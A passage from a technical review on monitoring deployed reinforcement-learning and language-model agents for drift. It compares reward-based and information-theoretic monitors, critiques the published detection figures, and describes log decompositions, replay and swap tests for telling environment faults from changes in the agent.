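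For PPO, the information monitor still detected more trials than reward did. Hafez and colleagues attribute this to counting an alarm on any channel as a detection, since the individual signals were too weak. False alarms matter most in such cases. With a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, about 0.64% of readings cross the three-sigma limit, compared with 0.27% with no shift. Over 120 independent windows, a single channel would cross the limit at least once in 54% of trials with the shift and 28% of trials without it.

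The reason the two kinds of agent differ is unclear. SAC rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied, and Hafez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this makes disturbances easier to see in the information measures. If they are right, an engineer would have to measure the advantage separately for each training method.

### The reward monitor and the missing seeds

The reward monitor pooled windows from every part of an episode into one mean and one standard deviation. A cheetah starts each episode almost at rest, so early windows have a low reward even when nothing is wrong. Including them widens the limits for all the later windows, so a real drop is more likely to go undetected. The information channels have the same problem, but not necessarily to the same degree. The Greenberg and Mannor test, which gives each part of an episode its own expected reward, would have been a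 much stronger baseline, as would a CUSUM on either series.

The choice of detector can matter as much as the choice of signal. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, the proposed detector caught changes in corrupted images 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than an earlier method when the change came late in the run. In one configuration, its median delay was 51 rounds, compared with 245 for the earlier method. Both methods ran on the same images and kept their false-alarm rates below 5%. A 4.4-fold difference between two monitors could therefore come entirely from how well their detection rules suit the data.

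There is also some doubt about which agents the results include. In their theory paper, which reports the same rates and delays, Hafez and colleagues say they excluded five seeds from the detection analyses because returns before the perturbation were too unstable to set a limit. Leaving out five of the 21 seeds would give 16 agents and 128 trials, but both papers report 168 trials and a t-test on 21 seeds. The percentages also fit 168 trials, since 150 detections out of 168 is 89.3% and no whole number out of 128 rounds to that figure. The published rates therefore seem to include the unstable agents.

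Including the agents with unstable reward baselines probably lowers the reward monitor's detection rate, because an unstable baseline makes its limits too wide. Even if that monitor detected nothing in their 40 trials, its rate for the other 16 agents would be 74 out of 128, or 58%, while the information monitor's would be at least 110 out of 128, or 86%. Excluding those agents could therefore narrow the gap but not close it.

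The more basic limitation is that the experiment doesn't test early warning, because each perturbation started suddenly at full strength and never got worse. In trials with moderate observation noise, P and forward uncertainty crossed their limits while reward stayed normal. Hafez and colleagues call this "silent degradation" and describe it as the typical early stage of a failure in deployment, but no failure followed in these trials. The agents may have tolerated the noise, as a good policy should. A test of early warning would use a fault that grows, such as a joint that weakens from full strength to 60% over 36 episodes. The lead time would be the time from the alarm until return falls below a set level.

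### A simulation with matched false alarms

One recent comparison, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), does match the false-alarm rates. It simulated a population of automated decision-makers at a bank that together made 400 decisions at each of 300 steps. The decisions fell into eight categories, one of them prohibited. Normally about 1% of decisions were in the prohibited category, and a violation began when the share passed 10%.

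Drift started at a random step between 60 and 139. For its first 70 steps, the seven permitted categories exchanged their probabilities while the prohibited share stayed constant. The prohibited share then started to rise towards 35%.

Two monitors watched the decisions. One tracked the share of prohibited decisions, much as a reward monitor tracks failures. The other used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to compare the current decisions with a fixed reference:

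M₂ = 1 − D_JS(observed ‖ expected) / log 2

M₂ is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no category in common. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set the alarm limits so that each monitor raised a false alarm in at most 5% of episodes without drift. Over 200 episodes, half of them with drift, both monitors eventually separated the episodes with drift perfectly from those without. The median alarm came 65 steps before the violation with M₂, compared with 12 steps for the outcome monitor.

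de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn against reading this as general superiority. They built the drift so that the harmless categories moved first, and the outcome monitor could not respond until the prohibited share began to rise. Most of the 53-step advantage therefore comes from their choice of a 70-step first phase. With a first phase of 10 steps, the advantage could hardly have been more than about 10. If the prohibited share had risen at once, there might have been none.

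The episodes without drift also seem to have had no other changes. In a real bank, customers' requests shift with the season, which would change the mix of permitted categories without leading to a violation. M₂ would raise a false alarm each time. The 5% false-alarm rate therefore applies only if every change in the mix of ordinary decisions leads to a violation.

M₂ also differs in kind from entropy and mutual information. It warned early because it compared each category with its own expected share. Entropy depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which category has which, so it stays the same when categories exchange probabilities. A monitor that tracked the entropy of the decisions would not have detected the drift in the first phase.

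De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose field tests of M₂ against simpler drift detectors, including multivariate CUSUM. They say the architecture should be revised or narrowed if M₂ adds nothing beyond what those detectors provide.

### Other recent comparisons

Other work from 2026 uses better controls than the HalfCheetah experiment but doesn't test mutual information or P against reward.

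*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares change detectors with raw return in teams of agents that learn together, and pairs each shifted run with a matched run that has no shift. When the reward function changed, SMA + KSWIN raised the alarm earlier than PPR, but it also raised hundreds of alarms both before and after the change, which makes it hard to use. PPR was slower but raised far fewer repeated alarms, and it still responded better than raw return. Making PPR more sensitive brought its alarms forward but also produced many more before any shift had happened. Delays varied widely between seeds. Under the rule used for HalfCheetah, one crossing counts as a detection and crossings in normal runs are not counted, so SMA + KSWIN would have looked best.

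*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors against nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. It compared scores from perturbed and clean runs at the same time step, so a detector got no credit for distinguishing a landing from a descent. Several detectors were accurate on disturbed observations and on switches between regimes, but delayed observations and changes in how actions affect the lander's movement remained difficult to detect.

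Those last two faults are the kind that a measure of the link between action and outcome ought to catch, so the benchmark would be a good test for P or MI(A;S'|S), but none of its eight detectors computes either. The closest one uses a set of neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest error among their sampled predictions. Like forward uncertainty, that score should rise when outcomes stop following from actions in the usual way, but it measures how far each outcome is from the networks' predictions, not just how scattered the outcomes are. Much simpler detectors can use the same log of observations and actions, such as one that measures each reading's distance from its normal mean. Hafez and colleagues compared their measures only with reward, so their results are evidence that the log contains useful warnings, but not that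 information measures are the best way to find them.

### Failures that leave the measures unchanged

Suppose an arm sorts two equally common types of part into a left and a right bin. S is the type of part, A is the bin the policy chooses, and S' is the bin where a camera then finds the part. The policy chooses correctly 90% of the time. The table gives the values, calculated from the definitions, before and after four changes.

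| Situation | Success | MI(S;A), bits | MI(S,A;S'), bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 90% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| A wiring fault inverts every action | 10% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The customer now wants the types in the opposite bins | 10% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Nine parts in ten are now of one type | 90% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Parts now come in two colours that don't matter | 90% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

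The wiring fault sends every part to the opposite bin from the one the policy chose. This ruins the sorting, but the choice still determines the outcome completely, and none of the measures change, including forward uncertainty, backward uncertainty and ΔH. In general, relabeling a variable's values one for one doesn't change mutual information. A CUSUM on success, designed for a fall from 90% to 10%, would raise the alarm after about five parts by the delay formula.

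The inversion is completely hidden only because the task starts over with each part. In a longer task, an arm with inverted movements would drift away from its target until it pressed against its limits. Its observed positions would then span a much narrower range, which would change the entropies. Even in the sorting task, comparing the whole table of triples with a stored reference, as M₂ does for decisions, would reveal the fault, because a part chosen for the left bin never ends up in the right one in normal operation.

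The customer's new wishes change only the reward, so no measure based on S, A and S' can detect them. The same is true of the higher control costs in Greenberg and Mannor's experiments. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a change in the reward mechanism as a separate type of shift, alongside changes in starting states, dynamics and observations. In its grid-world example, the reward for reaching the target falls from 10 to 1, while the cost of each move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. A frozen policy would keep taking a 20-move route to the target, even though its return would have fallen from almost 10 to −1.

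Rare accidents are also hard to detect from entropy. If collisions begin to occur on one step in a thousand, recording that new outcome adds at most about 0.011 bits to the entropy of S'. A reward monitor can give each collision a large penalty, whereas entropy depends on how often collisions happen but not on how bad they are.

Wide bins hide small errors. If a sensor's readings follow a normal distribution and are sorted into three equal-width bins that cover three standard deviations on either side of the mean, an offset of a tenth of a standard deviation moves only about 5% of the readings into a different bin. That offset may not matter for a running cheetah, but a small constant offset can cause an arm that inserts parts into tight holes to fail on most attempts.

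### Alarms about harmless changes

In the last two rows of the table, the measures change although the arm works as well as before, so an operator who trusted them would stop it unnecessarily. When one type of part becomes more common, MI(S;A) falls by more than half only because the parts are less varied, and P rises. When the parts come in two irrelevant colours, both kinds of mutual information stay the same, but the extra bit in H(S) lowers P by a quarter. Backward uncertainty rises by one bit because the colour can't be inferred from the final bin.

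Such alarms occur because the measures have moved far more than they fluctuate by chance, so any limit that prevents them would also hide real faults that move the measures by the same amount. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues note that M₂ can respond to harmless changes and can miss harms that don't change the monitored distribution.

A broader baseline removes some of these alarms. If the engineer records it while both colours of part are in use, a later mixture of colours looks normal. But a broader baseline also has a larger spread, so a real fault of a given size takes longer to detect. With independent readings, doubling the standard deviation halves d and makes the delay about four times as long. That would more than cancel the 2.4- to 2.9-fold advantage estimated for the SAC agents.

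Another option is to use the information alarm only as a reason to check outcomes. After an alarm, the operator of the sorting arm could inspect the next 50 parts by hand. If the success rate were still 90%, about 45 would be in the right bins. After the customer's change of mind, only about five would be, but no information alarm would have prompted the inspection. The operator therefore needs a separate check on outcomes that runs even when there is no information alarm.

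## Telling environment change from agent change

After an alarm, the operator has to find out what changed. Worn gripper pads need replacing and a bad software update needs undoing, yet both can lower the success rate by the same amount. The log of observations, actions and outcomes often helps narrow down the cause, but some faults look identical in the log, and the operator has to run tests to tell them apart.

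### Splitting the change into three parts

The probability of a logged step is p(s) · p(a|s) · p(s'|s, a), and the engineer can check each factor separately. A change in p(a|s) suggests that the agent changed, while a change in p(s'|s, a) suggests that the world or the actuators did. A change in p(s) can follow from either.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence splits in the same way, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. With p for the reference period and q for recent data, the chain rule is

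D(q‖p) = D[q(s)‖p(s)] + average of D[q(a|s)‖p(a|s)] + average of D[q(s'|s, a)‖p(s'|s, a)]

Both averages use the frequencies in the recent data.

Suppose an arm picks up parts that are either upright or tipped over. It should grip upright parts from above and tipped parts from the side, and it chooses the right grip 90% of the time. The right grip slips 5% of the time and the wrong grip 55%, so 10% of all grips slip. A slip leaves the part tipped over, and a new upright part arrives after a successful grip, so 10% of the arm's observations are of tipped parts.

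Now consider two faults. Worn pads raise the slip rates to 25% for the right grip and 75% for the wrong one. A bad update leaves the pads alone but makes the policy choose its grip at random. Either fault raises the overall slip rate to 30%, and the share of tipped parts rises with it. The chain rule gives these values, in bits:

| Fault | Observations | Actions | Outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
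| Worn pads | 0.22 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Random grips | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.96 |

The success rate and the mix of observations are the same for both faults, but the other two terms distinguish them. Action counts that ignore the observation would be misleading. With worn pads, the share of side grips rises from 18% to 34% because the arm meets more tipped parts, even though the policy hasn't changed.

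In a continuous log, the first term adds no new evidence, because each observation is the outcome of the previous step. With the other two terms, the delay formula for change detection gives a delay of about 44 steps for the worn pads and 18 for the random grips, at one false alarm per 10,000 steps. These figures assume the engineer knows in advance what each fault would look like.

The calculation is harder with real data. If the recent log contains a combination that never occurred in the reference period, the divergence is infinite, so the engineer has to add a small count to every cell or leave out combinations with too little reference data. Sampling error also makes the estimated terms positive even when nothing has changed. The engineer can allow for this by computing the same terms between two normal periods and using them as a baseline.

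Wide bins can make a frozen policy look as if it changed. Suppose the policy grips from above when a part tilts by less than 45 degrees and from the side otherwise, and one bin covers tilts from 30 to 60 degrees. If half the parts in that bin used to tilt by less than 45 degrees and only a tenth do now, the share of grips from above falls from 50% to 10%. A frozen policy with memory can also look as if it changed, because its actions depend on earlier observations that p(a|s) leaves out.

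### Faults that look the same in the log

Agent-side drift includes changes in the agent's sensors and actuators as well as its weights and software. The three factors don't follow that boundary. Which factor a hardware fault changes depends on where the engineer recorded the signal:

| Fault | What the log contains | Factor that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on a sensor | The clean signal, before the noise | p(a\|s): the same observation now leads to more varied actions |
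| Noise on a sensor | The noisy signal that the policy receives | p(s'\|s, a): outcomes become harder to predict |
| Weak joint | The commanded action | p(s'\|s, a): the same command now moves the arm less |
| Weak joint | The executed action | p(a\|s): the same observation now leads to smaller movements |

The table assumes a frozen policy that acts only on the current signal. In any of these cases, p(s) may change too.

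An engineer who logs only the noisy signal could therefore mistake a failing camera for a change in the environment. Logging only executed actions could lead the engineer to mistake a weak joint for a change in the policy and retrain a policy that works well.

Logging both the commanded and the executed action makes it possible to tell a weakened joint from a changed policy, because p(executed action | commanded action) changes when the joint weakens but not when the policy changes. Similarly, a second sensor for the same quantity makes it possible to tell a sensor fault from a policy change, as long as the two sensors don't share the error. For example, a camera could be used to check a joint encoder with a wrong zero point.

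Some changes remain ambiguous no matter how many signals the engineer logs. If the log omits something that affects the outcome, such as the weight of a part, heavier parts and a weaker motor can look the same. Lee and Shim make the related point that if the same action in the same state starts to produce a different result, the recorded state no longer contains everything that matters.

### The noise experiments on the Panda arm

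Reid and colleagues tested whether mutual information can tell sensor faults from actuator faults. They froze the trained Panda arm's policy and ran it for 20,000 steps. From step 10,000 they added Gaussian noise, in separate runs, to the observations or to the actions. The noise had a variance of 0.1, and a further run used action noise with a variance of 1.0. They compared windows of 2,000 steps before and after the noise began. These are the changes they report for a variance of 0.1, in bits:

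| Measure | Noise on actions | Noise on observations |
|---|---|---|
| MI(S;A) | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| MI(A;S') | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| MI(S,A;S') | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| MI(S;S') | −0.80 | −1.83 |
| H(S) | −0.034 | −0.093 |
| H(A) | −0.049 | −0.218 |

Under sensor noise, the mutual information between states and actions, MI(S;A), fell by 0.058 bits. That is 2% of the 2.83 bits it reached in training and by far the smallest of the four falls in mutual information. Estimation bias alone could shift MI(S;A) by more than that. The numbers therefore don't fit the abstract's claim that sensor noise causes "pronounced drops in state-action coupling", though they do fit its claim that actuator noise leaves that coupling intact.

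A small change in MI(S;A) suggests that the log contains the noisy signal, since the table of logging points predicts a small change in that case. The frozen policy still responds to that signal as before, so MI(S;A) can change only because the mix of observations does. MI(S;A) also stayed stable under action noise, which suggests that the log contains commanded actions, since random noise on the recorded actions should have weakened their link to the observations. Both inferences are tentative because Reid and colleagues don't specify which signals they recorded.

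Action noise and observation noise have nearly the same signature, because MI(S;A) hardly changes under either and the other three kinds of mutual information fall under both. The falls were larger under observation noise, 2.3 times as large for MI(S;S') and 4.9 times as large for MI(S,A;S'). But their size also depends on the severity of the fault. MI(S;S') fell by 1.32 bits under the stronger action noise, compared with 1.83 bits under observation noise. An operator who sees MI(S;S') fall by 1.3 bits can't tell whether the cause is a badly damaged actuator or a slightly noisy sensor.

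Equal variances don't make the two faults equally severe. A variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the observation noise is in the same units as the workspace, which is 1 unit across, its typical error is about three times the 0.1-unit distance that counts as reaching the target. That would be a severe sensor fault, and the experiment doesn't show what a mild one would look like.

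MI(S,A;S') is the sum of MI(S;S') and MI(A;S'|S), so the published changes imply that MI(A;S'|S) rose by 0.68 bits under action noise and by 1.24 bits under observation noise. These increases are puzzling because noise would not normally make actions more informative about outcomes. One likely cause is the bias from state-action pairs that rarely recur within a window.

### Whether forward and backward uncertainty locate the source

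Hafez and colleagues propose using ΔH, forward minus backward uncertainty, to locate a failure. The gripping arm gives a simple test, with values calculated from the definitions:

| Situation | Forward, bits | Backward, bits | ΔH, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.36 | 0.83 | −0.47 |
| Worn pads | 0.81 | 1.28 | −0.47 |
| Random grips | 0.64 | 1.64 | −1.00 |

Either fault raises both uncertainties, so neither uncertainty alone shows which fault occurred. ΔH separates the faults better. In a steady loop it equals −H(A|S), so it changes when the policy changes but not when the pads wear.

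But the variety of the actions is only one property of the policy, so relying on it can hide a policy change or suggest one that never happened. Suppose the update had made the arm choose the wrong grip nine times out of ten. Half its grips would slip, but its choices would be as consistent as before, so ΔH would stay at −0.47 and the operator would blame the pads. Or suppose a policy is 90% consistent with upright parts but has always chosen at random with tipped ones. If worn pads raise the share of tipped parts from 10% to 30%, ΔH moves from −0.52 to −0.63, and the operator would blame the policy even though it hadn't changed. Comparing p(a|s) separately for upright and tipped parts gives the right answer in both cases.

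The published figures for the Panda arm allow a second test. If H(S') changed by as much as H(S) under action noise (an actuator fault), then forward uncertainty rose by 0.09 bits and backward uncertainty by 0.03. Under observation noise (a sensor fault), they rose by 0.42 and 0.34 bits. ΔH therefore rose by similar amounts, 0.05 bits with the actuator fault and 0.08 bits with the sensor fault, so the operator could not have used it to tell which fault had occurred.

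### Detectors that predict outcomes

With continuous data, a learned model can take the place of the table of counts for p(s'|s, a). Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built such a detector:

1. Run the trained policy in the normal environment for 50 episodes and record S, A and S'.
2. Train five neural networks on 90% of the data. Each one predicts the mean and variance of S' from S and A.
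3. In deployment, draw 200 possible outcomes from each network at every step.
4. Measure how far each one is from the outcome that occurred, and use the smallest error as the score.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a limit set on the remaining 10% of the normal data.

Haider and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks by changing body masses, applying an outside force, or altering the actions by scaling them, shifting them or adding noise. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen disturbed step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With severe disturbances, the AUC was 0.96 in CartPole, 0.93 in HalfCheetah, 0.90 in Reacher and 0.85 in Pusher. With disturbances of about 1%, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, but those disturbances changed the reward by at most 1%.

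The CartPole result is useful evidence for early warning. Severe disturbances lowered the reward by only 2% because the policy compensated for them. Detectors that used only the states also did poorly, with an AUC of 0.55 or less, because the pole stayed in its usual range. The dynamics model detected the disturbances because the usual actions no longer had their usual effects. It had less of an advantage in HalfCheetah, where a simple comparison with the nearest recorded triples of state, action and next state did just as well.

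Haider and colleagues count altered actions as changes in the environment's dynamics. This suits a log of commanded actions, but an alarm may then come from a weak motor as easily as from a heavier load. Sensor faults can also trigger the detector. Its AUC was at least 0.99 for Gaussian sensor noise in all seven environments of another benchmark. The detector was much less reliable for slow sensor drift, with AUCs of 0.57 in CartPole, 0.63 in Walker and 0.65 in HalfCheetah.

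A changed policy could also cause a false alarm about the environment. The networks learn only from actions that the original policy took. If an update makes the arm move in new ways, the networks have to predict the outcomes of movements that were not in their training data, and their errors are likely to grow even though the environment is the same. Recording some reference data with deliberately varied actions would reduce this problem.

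Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, leave the action out. Their detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress S' and then try to reconstruct it with the help of S. A transition that was rare in training is hard to reconstruct, so a large error suggests a change. In each of four tasks, they ran 1,000 normal episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the actions, and 500 with randomly changed physical settings. The AUC for changed environments was higher than that of the Haider detector in every task:

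| Task | Transition estimation, from S | Dynamics model, from S and A |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 |

But leaving out the action makes the source harder to locate. What the networks learn is

p(s'|s) = Σ p(a|s) · p(s'|s, a), summed over all actions

A new policy changes this sum just as a new environment does. All the tests kept the policy fixed, so they don't show how often a harmless policy update would trigger the detector. The detector also reacts to states that were rare in training, which Prashant and colleagues intended.

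The guarantee in the title is weaker than it seems. Prashant and colleagues sort the reconstruction errors from normal transitions in ascending order and set the limit a fraction δ of the way up the list. They conclude that the detector catches at least 1 − δ of the changed transitions. With δ = 0.05, a single network would flag 95% of changed transitions if their errors are at least as large as normal ones, but it would also flag 95% of normal transitions. An alarm requires all five networks to exceed the limit. If the networks' errors were independent, about 77% of normal transitions would still cause an alarm, and the guaranteed detection rate would also fall to 77%. The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms. This problem doesn't affect the AUC results, which don't depend on the choice of limit.

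### A detector that predicts actions

Fang and Zdun (2024), in *Detecting Environment Drift in Reinforcement Learning Using a Gaussian Process*, detect drift by predicting the agent's actions instead of their outcomes. Their detector, GPAction, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. GPAction learns to predict the agent's actions, then monitors the mean squared error of those predictions. It outperformed three other detectors across four environments with continuous actions. Its error also separated normal operation from drift more clearly than the error of a Gaussian process that predicted states.

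Fang and Zdun used errors in predicting the agent's actions to detect changes in the environment, which is surprising because such errors should indicate a changed policy. A plausible explanation is that drift takes the agent to observations that were rare in the predictor's training data, where it mispredicts the actions of an unchanged policy. A rise in prediction error is therefore a useful alarm but weak evidence that the agent changed.

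An engineer who has a stored copy of the original policy doesn't need a learned predictor, because the copy gives the exact action or action probabilities for any observation. If the deployed agent responds differently to the same complete input, the agent has changed, however unfamiliar the input is.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Lee and Shim compare sequences of states over an episode. They sort the states into bins and treat each episode as a string of symbols. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance also counts swapping two neighbouring symbols as a single edit. Dynamic time warping aligns sequences that follow a similar course at different speeds.

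Their first test used a 5-by-5 maze in which each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. They kept the policy fixed, added random noise to the move probabilities and generated 1,000 episodes at each noise level. They used ten measures of each episode's distance from the best path, then compared the average distances with and without the noise using a t-test. Three of the ten measures, including a similarity score based on dynamic time warping, detected all eight cases of drift. None of the ten gave a false alarm in ten comparisons without drift. This is limited evidence of reliability, because a method with a 10% false-alarm rate would pass ten comparisons about a third of the time.

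The average Levenshtein distance did not grow steadily with the noise. It was 2.65 without noise and 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 at the four noise levels. A monitor would have to detect both increases and decreases, and the size of the change would be a poor guide to the severity of the drift.

The second test used CartPole and changed gravity or pole length in small steps. Two measures, one based on Damerau–Levenshtein distance and the other on dynamic time warping, detected all 14 changes. However, Lee and Shim trained a new policy for each setting, so the agent and the environment changed together. Policies trained separately in the same environment can also behave differently, and the test can't separate that difference from the effect of changing the environment.

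The comparisons without drift don't resolve this. At a pole length of 0.5, pairs of episodes averaged a Levenshtein similarity of about 0.42 in the drift test and about 0.94 in the test without drift, so something other than the pole length must have differed between the two tests. Lee and Shim also mark two results as significant despite p-values of 0.51 and 0.38, which adds one detection to the total for each of two weaker measures.

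A trajectory depends on the starting state, the policy and the environment, so an edit distance can't show which of them changed. In the maze, the source of the change was known only because the policy was fixed. An engineer can reason the same way after confirming that the deployed policy is unchanged. Running a single CartPole policy at two gravity settings would have tested the effect of the environment alone.

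### Replay and swap tests

The engineer can test the source of drift directly by changing one part at a time. The easiest check is to compare the checksum of the deployed weights and the version numbers of the surrounding software with those from the reference period. A matching checksum rules out changed weights, but the image-processing library or the agent's memory may still have changed.

A replay test covers the whole software path:

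1. While the agent works normally, save several hundred raw inputs, including camera images, joint readings, instructions and any memory the policy uses.
2. Save the action or the action probabilities that the agent produced for each input.
3. After an alarm, feed the same inputs to the present agent with the motors disconnected.
4. Compare its outputs with the saved ones.

A deterministic policy rerun on stored inputs should reproduce its old outputs apart from rounding errors. For a policy with random choices, the engineer compares the probabilities or fixes the random seed. Worn sensors and weak joints can't affect the result because the inputs are stored, so a difference means that the policy or its software changed. If the outputs match, the fault is probably in the hardware or the world, although the agent may still behave differently on inputs outside the stored set. The engineer can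 reduce the chance of missing such a change by also running the old and current agents on some inputs recorded just before the alarm.

Replay shows whether the agent acts differently, not whether it acts worse. For that, the engineer runs two swap tests: the old agent in the present environment, and the present agent in a simulator that reproduces the reference conditions. The old agent should also run in the simulator, as a check that it still achieves its original score there. If the present agent fails in the present environment, the two swap tests have four possible outcomes:

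| | Present agent succeeds in the reference simulator | Present agent fails in the reference simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent succeeds in the present environment | The fault is intermittent, or it needs the new agent and the new conditions together | The agent changed |
| Old agent fails in the present environment | The environment, sensors or actuators changed | Both sides changed |

The top-left result may be correct. Suppose an update makes the arm grip more gently. The gentle grip works with new pads, and the old, firm grip still works with worn ones. Only the combination of a gentle grip and worn pads fails.

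In these tests the old policy runs on the present robot, with its worn pads and noisy camera, so the bottom-left result can't show whether the change is in the robot's body or its surroundings. To tell these apart, the engineer can fit new pads or run the old policy on a freshly serviced robot in the same place. The second robot needs its own baseline, because even robots of the same design can perform differently with the same policy.

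When both sides have changed, the engineer may want to know how much each contributed. Suppose the success rates are as follows:

| | Reference conditions | Present conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 95% | 65% |
| Present agent | 75% | 60% |

Success fell by 35 percentage points overall. If the environment changes first, it accounts for 30 points and the agent for 5. If the agent changes first, it accounts for 20 and the environment for 15. Neither split is the correct one, because the effects of the two changes overlap. The table still helps in choosing a repair. Restoring the old agent in present conditions would gain only 5 points, while restoring the old conditions with the present agent would gain 15.

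Comparing these rates reliably requires enough runs. With 50 runs per cell, the difference between rates of 95% and 75% is about 2.9 times its standard error, and with 20 runs it is about 1.8 times. Using the same starting positions in every cell reduces the noise. On real robots, unlike in simulators, a failing policy can damage parts or equipment during the test. The tests also require a working copy of the old agent, which an operator may not have if an outside provider hosts the model.

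### Agents that keep learning

If an agent is still training, p(a|s) changes constantly, so a difference in the replay test doesn't by itself indicate a fault. As a baseline, the engineer needs to measure how much p(a|s) usually changes between checkpoints (saved versions of the agent) during normal learning. A sudden, larger change justifies a swap test, which shows whether the new behaviour is also worse.

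Learning also makes the source of a change harder to identify. As the pads wear, a learning arm may start to grip more tightly, so its policy p(a|s) changes because the dynamics p(s'|s, a) did. The order of the changes helps identify the source. If outcomes changed in March and the policy changed in April, wear probably came first. The engineer can date the policy change by replaying one set of inputs through every checkpoint, but only if the agent saves checkpoints often enough.

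Forgetting is a form of agent-side drift in which learning something new destroys an earlier ability. Suppose a robot arm in an unheated workshop learns in winter to handle stiff, cold pads. It keeps training through the summer, when the pads are soft, and gradually loses the ability to handle stiff ones. In the first cold week of the next winter, its success rate falls. The arm worked in the same conditions last winter, so the fall reflects a change in the agent, even though it coincides with the cold weather and both observations and outcomes change that week.

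Last winter's checkpoint succeeds in the present cold, while the present agent fails in a simulator set to last winter's conditions, so the swap tests correctly show that the agent changed. With a baseline recorded in summer, the operator would have attributed the failures to the environment instead, because present conditions do differ from summer's.

The drift in this example began months before the failure, but no monitor of the live log could have detected it in July. The arm encountered no cold pads that month, so neither its rewards nor any information measure contained evidence about the winter grip. Replaying last winter's inputs every month would have shown the change in the arm's responses. An agent can learn a different grip that is just as good, so a run in the winter simulator would then have been needed to check whether the new responses still worked.

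Lee and Shim mention work that tries to limit forgetting during training by treating the changing conditions as an outside context and constraining the policy's updates. Tight constraints could also slow the learning of new conditions, so the engineer has to test for both problems. One test for slow learning is to train copies of the present agent and an early checkpoint on the same new task in a simulator. If the present agent learns much more slowly, it has lost plasticity, and the log may show p(s'|s, a) changing while p(a|s) hardly changes.

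## Drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent pursues a task by generating text, and a program around it carries out part of that text as tool calls, such as a database query or an edit to a file. The operator often rents the model from a provider, in which case they have no weights to checksum and often no old copy to run in a swap test. They can, however, log nearly everything the model reads and writes.

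### Observations, actions and outcomes in text

S is the context, meaning all the text the model receives before it generates: standing instructions, the user's request, earlier messages, tool results and any notes retrieved from memory. A is the model's next output, either a tool call with its arguments or a message. S' is the context after the tool or the user replies. The policy is the model with its sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

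Counting doesn't work with these definitions because a full context almost never recurs and S' contains all of S and A, so every window would be saturated. A monitor has to reduce the text to something that repeats, which limits what it can detect. If A is only the name of the tool, for example, the monitor can't detect that an agent has started deleting the wrong files.

Drift can develop on three time scales:

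| Time scale | What changes | Does the same full context still get the same action probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Within one session | The context, which grows with every step | Yes |
| Across sessions | Notes that the agent saves and later retrieves | Yes, if the log counts the retrieved notes as part of the context |
| Across versions of the served model | The weights or the provider's serving software | No |

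### Drift within a session

Failures accumulate in long sessions even if the agent doesn't change. An agent with a 2% chance of failure at every step fails in about a third of 20-step sessions. A change in the hazard, which is the share of sessions still running without failure that fail at the next step, would be evidence of drift.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, estimated this hazard from 84,540 runs with eight model families. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait for a delayed reward or claim it at once, which ended the run. The reasons agents wrote for claiming were more impulsive early in the run, and later more often cited fatigue or a weighing of costs and benefits. The written reasons may not have caused the choices, and the game is much simpler than an office task with real tools.

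#### Token statistics

Hafez and colleagues tested bipredictability, P, on conversations. A small student model, Llama 3.1 8B, talked with one of three teacher models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini or a preview of Gemini Pro. S was all the earlier text, A was the student's reply and S' was the teacher's next message. The study covered 4,574 turns in 34 combinations of test, teacher and setting. The student had no tools, so the results apply directly to dialogue but only indirectly to agents that act.

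In three of the tests, Hafez and colleagues let the conversation run normally for 30 turns, then injected contradictions, abrupt changes of topic or non-sequiturs at turns 31, 46, 61, 76 and 91. They report that P and ΔH detected the disruptions in all nine trials, a number that fits one conversation for each pairing of teacher and type of disruption. If the trials were independent, the lower 95% confidence bound on the detection rate is 72%.

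They don't report a false-alarm rate, although they have suitable data. One of their undisturbed tests switched unpredictably between styles of question for 200 turns. Running the detector on it would show how often ordinary variety triggers a false alarm.

It's also unclear what the token-based P measures. Counting the tokens in S, A and S' gives three separate frequency lists, but a joint entropy needs a rule for pairing tokens from different lists, which the paper doesn't give. If the joint entropy is the entropy of the pooled text, the result isn't mutual information in the usual sense. Suppose two texts of equal length each have an entropy of 5 bits. If they have no words in common, their pooled entropy is 6 bits, and the formula gives 5 + 5 − 6 = 4 bits. If their word frequencies are identical, it gives 5 bits. Two unrelated texts would therefore score almost as high as two identical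 ones, and P would mainly reflect shared vocabulary.

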